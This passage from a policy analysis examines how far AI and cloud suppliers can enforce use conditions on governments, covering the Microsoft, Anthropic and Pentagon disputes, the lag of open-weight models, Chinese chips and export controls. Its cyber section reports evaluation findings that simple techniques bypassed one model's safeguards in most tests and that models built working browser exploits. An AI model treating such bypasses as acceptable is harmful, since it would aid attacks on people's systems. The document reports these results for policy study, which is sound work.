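Employees and journalists may therefore detect more than software does, but relying on them has its own weaknesses. After the Guardian's August report, senior Microsoft executives worried that some staff in Israel had concealed information from the first review, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft has since created a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages staff security clearances in some countries. An employee with a foreign clearance may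 be legally barred from telling headquarters what a customer is doing. The reported ban on surveillance in Microsoft's agreement with G42 depends on similar checks, in a country where speaking to a journalist is much more dangerous.

### What other developers allow

A developer's published policy is only a partial guide to what its government customers may do, because a contract can override it. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under that order, a supplier that wants to keep a stricter limit must get an exception or give up the contract.

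Most of the large developers had already relaxed their rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Google's AI principles ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, until the company deleted both pledges in February 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Llama is open-weight, so Meta could not have monitored their use of it anyway. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work shortly before Anthropic refused it.

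OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the company's agreement with the Pentagon prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sound like Anthropic's two limits. However, the passages OpenAI first published allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. The company soon added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans.

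A contract that prohibits only unlawful surveillance gives the supplier another reason to object when officials break the law, but it does not restrict anything the law allows. Amodei objected that the law allows too much, including the bulk purchase of Americans' personal data. OpenAI, however, said it would run its own safeguards on the Pentagon's cloud and involve staff with security clearances. If those arrangements work, OpenAI could be better able to monitor compliance with its looser limit than Anthropic was with its stricter one.

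### Whether the terms are enforceable

Microsoft showed that a company can enforce its terms against a powerful government customer. It enforced them against Israel, a valued customer for years, while the country was at war. Few governments have been as quick to punish an ally once they had evidence that it misused weapons.

But the penalty came too late and hurt the customer too little to deter much. The programme had reportedly run since 2022, and Microsoft missed it in its first review. In the compliance model, p was low until journalists intervened, and V − A was also small if the unit could move its archive to another cloud in a few days. Another agency could reasonably conclude that it should keep a backup and avoid publicity.

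Anthropic's limits were even harder to enforce. Lin's order describes them as purely contractual, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The company's real power was to refuse a new contract. It could use that power only when the Pentagon openly asked for permission, and a customer planning to break its word would not ask.

Better enforcement would also have made Anthropic's terms less acceptable to the Pentagon. In his memo, Michael treated Anthropic's possible ability to disable Claude as a threat to military operations. But a supplier needs some power of this kind to stop misuse, and Anthropic defended itself in court by proving that it had none. A military customer is therefore likely to accept limits most readily when the supplier cannot enforce them.

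Enforcing terms of use can also be expensive for the supplier. Anthropic told the court that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Refusing also brought some benefits. In an April order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court cited Amodei's remark to staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Anthropic was second in the App Store. A less famous supplier that refused the same demand could expect similar punishment but less favorable publicity.

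### Whether one refusal changes what governments do

There is little sign that Microsoft's decision stopped the Israeli unit's surveillance. Nobody has shown publicly that Amazon accepted the unit's archive, but if it did, the decision mainly changed which company stored the calls. The decision may also have caused some expense and delay, and made other cloud companies more cautious about similar work.

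A joint refusal could have done much more. Unit 8200 reportedly went to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store so many calls itself, and only a few companies can offer storage on that scale. If all of them had refused, the unit would have had to record fewer people or build its own data centres, which would probably have taken months or years.

The Pentagon's best alternative to Claude was good enough for it to walk away, but it was still interested in Anthropic's models. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. Within weeks of Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, officials were discussing how to use its Mythos model. A refusal over Mythos might therefore have carried more weight than one over Claude. But RUSI cautions that a company already under that designation has little leverage to refuse further requests.

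Even so, the Pentagon kept its "any lawful use" policy. It is also unclear what government conduct Anthropic's refusal could have changed, because the government has not announced plans to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. The refusal may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI promised limits on the same two subjects while the dispute was front-page news. Altman said that OpenAI already held these principles, so the timing suggests but does not prove that the refusal influenced OpenAI.

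### Who should set the limits?

The government objects that voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for how the armed forces behave, but don't elect software suppliers. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. In practice, if every supplier set its own limits, commanders would also have to remember which model they could use for which task. A supplier with different politics might refuse to help with a defensive war that most citizens supported.

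Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer objects to a supplier that becomes essential to a military mission and still reserves control over lawful uses. The objection is reasonable if a supplier changes its terms during an operation, but weaker if both sides agreed to the limits in advance, and Anthropic's two limits had been in place throughout its work with the Pentagon.

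Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned broad categories of use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. A letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, argued that Congress created supply-chain designations to deal with foreign adversaries, so using one to punish an American company for its safeguards set a dangerous precedent. On this view, a company may choose what to sell while leaving decisions about how to fight to the Pentagon.

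That reply is convincing as long as other suppliers exist. One company's refusal then leaves the government free to carry out its policy, but does little for the people the company wants to protect. If every capable supplier refuses, those people are better protected, but a few executives have in effect set national policy. Companies that want their refusals to change what governments do therefore have to answer the democratic objection more fully than companies that only want to avoid taking part.

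The objection also assumes that the people affected can vote. Americans can elect a Congress that restricts domestic surveillance, but Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so they had no comparable way to object to Unit 8200's archive. Berger argues that courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and that Israel's security services were under pressure to expand surveillance after failing to prevent the October 2023 Hamas attack. Companies may then be one of the few outside checks on surveillance.

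Berger doubts that companies are well placed to judge such cases alone. A company may drop a lawful programme because of bad publicity, or keep an abusive one because it is profitable. If cut-offs become common, intelligence agencies may stop using commercial clouds, and suppliers would then see even less of what the agencies do. Berger recommends that companies publish clear rules in advance and that US lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in cut-offs. Legislation could settle much of the dispute over domestic surveillance, since "any lawful use" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited. A US law would be less suited to protecting Palestinians, because the American government would be deciding how far an American company could restrain an ally.

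## Open-weight models and Chinese suppliers as alternatives

A recipient that refuses American conditions can download an open-weight model, pay a Chinese company for access to a hosted model, or buy Chinese chips. The most useful option determines A, the value of the recipient's best alternative. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese and about three months behind the best model on public sale. Chinese chip makers were much further from replacing Nvidia.

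### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first performed as well as a given open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

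Figures from release day therefore make the lag look shorter than it usually is. Epoch AI, a research group, instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index of many benchmarks and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of simulated resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score outright, the average rose to six months.

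Other researchers test particular abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers software, science and mathematics. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fitted trends to data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

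| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4, or 6 under the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
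| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | Best open-weight models | 7 |

The measured lag of open models depends partly on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI's results show the same pattern. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. Developers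 may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones.

The gap also tends to widen on longer tasks. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

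Open models do especially well at coding, where developers have plenty of public examples and can check answers automatically. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building websites in July 2026. But Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional work graded by experts, which on the standard Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time.

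It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed frontier models is closing. On hacking, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the lag had shortened by mid-2026. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and has since grown slightly.

### Who uses Chinese models and chips

Chinese models are already popular outside China. OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's figures leave out businesses that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and anyone who runs a downloaded model privately, so they are a poor guide to the whole market.

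In a survey commissioned by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, which Mozilla blames on a shortage of good tools for running them. Whatever the reason, a recipient that loses a closed model may need months to make an open one work, even if the two score equally on benchmarks.

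RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

Much less is publicly known about exports of Chinese AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C has about 80 per cent of the computing speed of an Nvidia H100 and roughly a third of the speed of a Blackwell B200. If the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year in the UAE's 2025 framework were Blackwells, they would have more than twice the computing power of all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026.

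China also needs its chips at home. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 per cent to the United States. Known foreign orders for Chinese chips are small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but the minister's office soon withdrew the remarks. Days earlier, BIS had warned that using such chips could violate US export controls. A country that chooses Huawei's chips may therefore risk losing access to Nvidia's.

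### Why a constant lag need not mean constant leverage

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose that open-weight models improve at the same pace but are 7.2 months behind, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. If g is the lag and d is the doubling time, then:

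Leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(g ÷ d) = 2^(7.2 ÷ 3.6) = 4

When the leading model can complete 24-hour tasks, the follower can complete 6-hour tasks. After another 3.6 months, the leader can complete 48-hour tasks and the follower 12-hour tasks. The leader's tasks are still four times as long, but the difference has grown from 18 hours to 36.

A given lag also matters more when progress is faster. Using a doubling time of 5.5 months for task length, Mozilla calculated that open models' 4.4-month lag meant closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. At METR's newer, faster pace, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

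The example assumes that both kinds of model improve smoothly and at the same rate, and that the results for software apply to other work. The equal rate is particularly doubtful, because Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks that open models could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But trends over such short periods are unreliable, and the pace METR reported in November is faster than either.

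A supplier's leverage also depends on what the longer tasks are worth. Once an open model can do 6-hour tasks, it can often do a job that takes a person four hours. The leading model will probably make fewer mistakes, but the supplier has lost most of its leverage over that job. If open models stay 7.2 months behind, each new ability gives the supplier strong leverage for about that long. The supplier's total leverage grows only if its new abilities are worth more than the ones open models have just matched.

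Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. But once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls sharply.

### When an older model is good enough

A recipient can already do much everyday work without frontier models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. In their view, nobody used DeepSeek's earlier R1 for economically valuable work, although it caused a sensation in January 2025.

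Open models can also be cheaper. In AISI's tests, attempting a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models completed less of the attack. For a task that all three can complete, a cheaper open model may be worth more to the recipient than the frontier model.

These alternatives greatly limit what a supplier can demand. In the earlier example with good monitoring, a recipient would give up 10 units to comply with a condition only if it would lose at least 31 units without access. A government that wants AI mainly to translate documents and process permits would lose far less than that. The same is probably true of a government that wants to transcribe phone calls or search messages for dissent, because older models can do much of this work. Withholding frontier models is therefore a weak way to enforce rights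 conditions.

Relative ability matters more in a contest such as cybersecurity, where defenders need to find a network's flaws before attackers do, and attackers can download open models too. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests.

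Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI also found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 dangerous. They gave the model security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

A power company that relies on GLM-5.3 has no head start over criminals who use the same model. If it accepts the conditions for access to a newer closed model, it has several months to repair flaws that open models cannot yet find. V − A can therefore stay large in cyber defence even if open models lag only a short time behind closed ones. Armies, intelligence agencies and financial traders also compete against opponents who keep improving.

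Better models are only part of cyber defence. RUSI warns that focusing on frontier AI can distract from basic measures, such as proper authentication and protection against phishing. A recipient that has neglected these may gain more by improving them than by accepting conditions to get the latest model.

### The case that leverage will be short-lived

An open-weight release permanently raises the minimum capability that every recipient can get without conditions. The supplier has to stay ahead of this minimum and cannot lower it by withdrawing its own products. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks at the right chokepoints.

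Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, so a government that distrusts Chinese technology can instead use an American model about six months behind the frontier. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Allowing these models reduces the leverage the United States gets from controlling access to closed ones.

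Restrictions also encourage recipients to invest in alternatives. RUSI expects developing countries to rely more on open weights, accept being a few months behind and spend their money on skills, data and national models. Examples include Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in South-East Asia. They may never match frontier models, but they can give officials the experience to adapt the next open release quickly.

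Supplier governments may be slow to notice that they have lost leverage. According to Axios, US policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, until Kimi K3 undermined those estimates. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models.

### The case that it will last

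Open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which occupy 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 14 of them to hold one copy, and running the model takes more memory. A ministry could afford that, but a country that wants millions of people or thousands of AI agents to use the model at once needs a large data centre, and Nvidia is still the main source of chips for one.

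Better open models may make chips more valuable. A country that had no use for a large data centre when open models were poor may want one now that it can run Kimi there. The United States can then gain leverage through chips while losing it through models. But Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored only ten points below the top model on a leading index. A government with a narrow purpose, such as monitoring its opponents, may never need enough chips for a supplier to notice.

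Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models. Leading developers keep some of their best models private, so the comparison may understate their lead. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was significantly less capable at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

A developer can use a private model as leverage only if it is willing to offer someone access. If Anthropic judges a model too dangerous for any foreign user, no foreign government can earn access through good behaviour. Withholding the model can still prolong the developer's lead, because competitors cannot train their own models on its answers. The developer must therefore choose between offering its best model as a reward and withholding it to protect that lead.

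Leverage from controlling access to models therefore looks short-lived for most civilian uses and more durable in contests such as cyber defence. Leverage from controlling large quantities of chips should last longer than either, at least until Huawei or another Chinese company can export them in volume. But the United States' most lasting advantage would then be in chips, which are harder to withdraw than hosted access.

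### What China asks in return

Chinese leaders present their help as free of political conditions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and the government's action plan on AI governance called for helping developing countries while respecting national sovereignty. This offer appeals to governments that resent outside scrutiny of their police or AI laws.

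The terms of individual AI deals are mostly secret, but Chinese loan contracts suggest what they might contain. In 2021, Anna Gelpern and colleagues studied 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 governments. Many barred the borrower from revealing the terms. Every contract in the sample from the state-owned China Development Bank treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default. A government that financed a Huawei data centre with such a loan would accept a condition on its foreign policy, though not on how it used AI. It would also depend on Huawei for repairs and upgrades.

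A downloaded Chinese model comes with no such obligation. Its developer can attach a licence, but has little means of enforcing it abroad. For a recipient that wants to avoid every supplier's conditions, open weights are better than either country's data centres.

China may not always allow its companies to publish their best models. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. The prohibitions would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

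China's draft export controls distinguish between transferring technology and providing a service. They would apply to companies that deploy a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not to companies whose foreign customers use it through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Some transfers have required advance registration since the day the ministries published the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

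These rules would not affect existing downloads of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. But even a simplified licence would let Beijing refuse later releases, so recipients could no longer count on getting them. If China allowed only hosted access to its best models, it could cut off foreign users as suddenly as the United States did in June 2026, and countries that had turned to Chinese models to escape that risk would face it again.

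### Would two suppliers compete conditions away?

Some nuclear suppliers and aid donors relaxed their conditions when they faced rivals. Facing similar competition, AI suppliers would probably drop rights conditions first. China does not require them, the United States has seldom insisted on them, and a government that relies on surveillance has a strong reason to choose the supplier that sets fewer conditions.

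Security conditions are likely to last longer than other conditions, because the United States imposes them mainly to protect itself. It gains little from winning a customer that would pass American chips to China. Washington might accept weaker safeguards or fewer audits to win a sale, but it is unlikely to let a buyer resell to Chinese companies.

The American and Chinese governments share some interests in safety. A pathogen designed with an open-weight model would threaten both countries, wherever the model came from, and criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese companies. According to AsiaOne, China's commerce ministry said that one aim of its draft controls was to prevent misuse. Z.ai trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to develop an exploit in ten tasks without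 such obvious warning signs. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on minimum terms for nuclear exports during the Cold War. AI suppliers would need a stricter agreement, because a developer that publishes weights supplies everyone, while a nuclear supplier that ignored the terms helped one customer at a time. The agreement would have to cover which models developers may publish and bind American companies such as Amazon, but the US government has already declined to ban open weights.

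Kimi K3's release suggests how such a minimum might work. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment before the weights were due. The two governments could agree on a longer interval between hosted access and the release of weights, with tests for specified dangers, and require developers to withhold the weights of any model that failed.

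A breach would be relatively easy to detect because anyone can test a published model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission or an inspector in China. But by the time a breach was found, other people would have copies of the model, so the threat of a penalty would have to deter the developer before publication.
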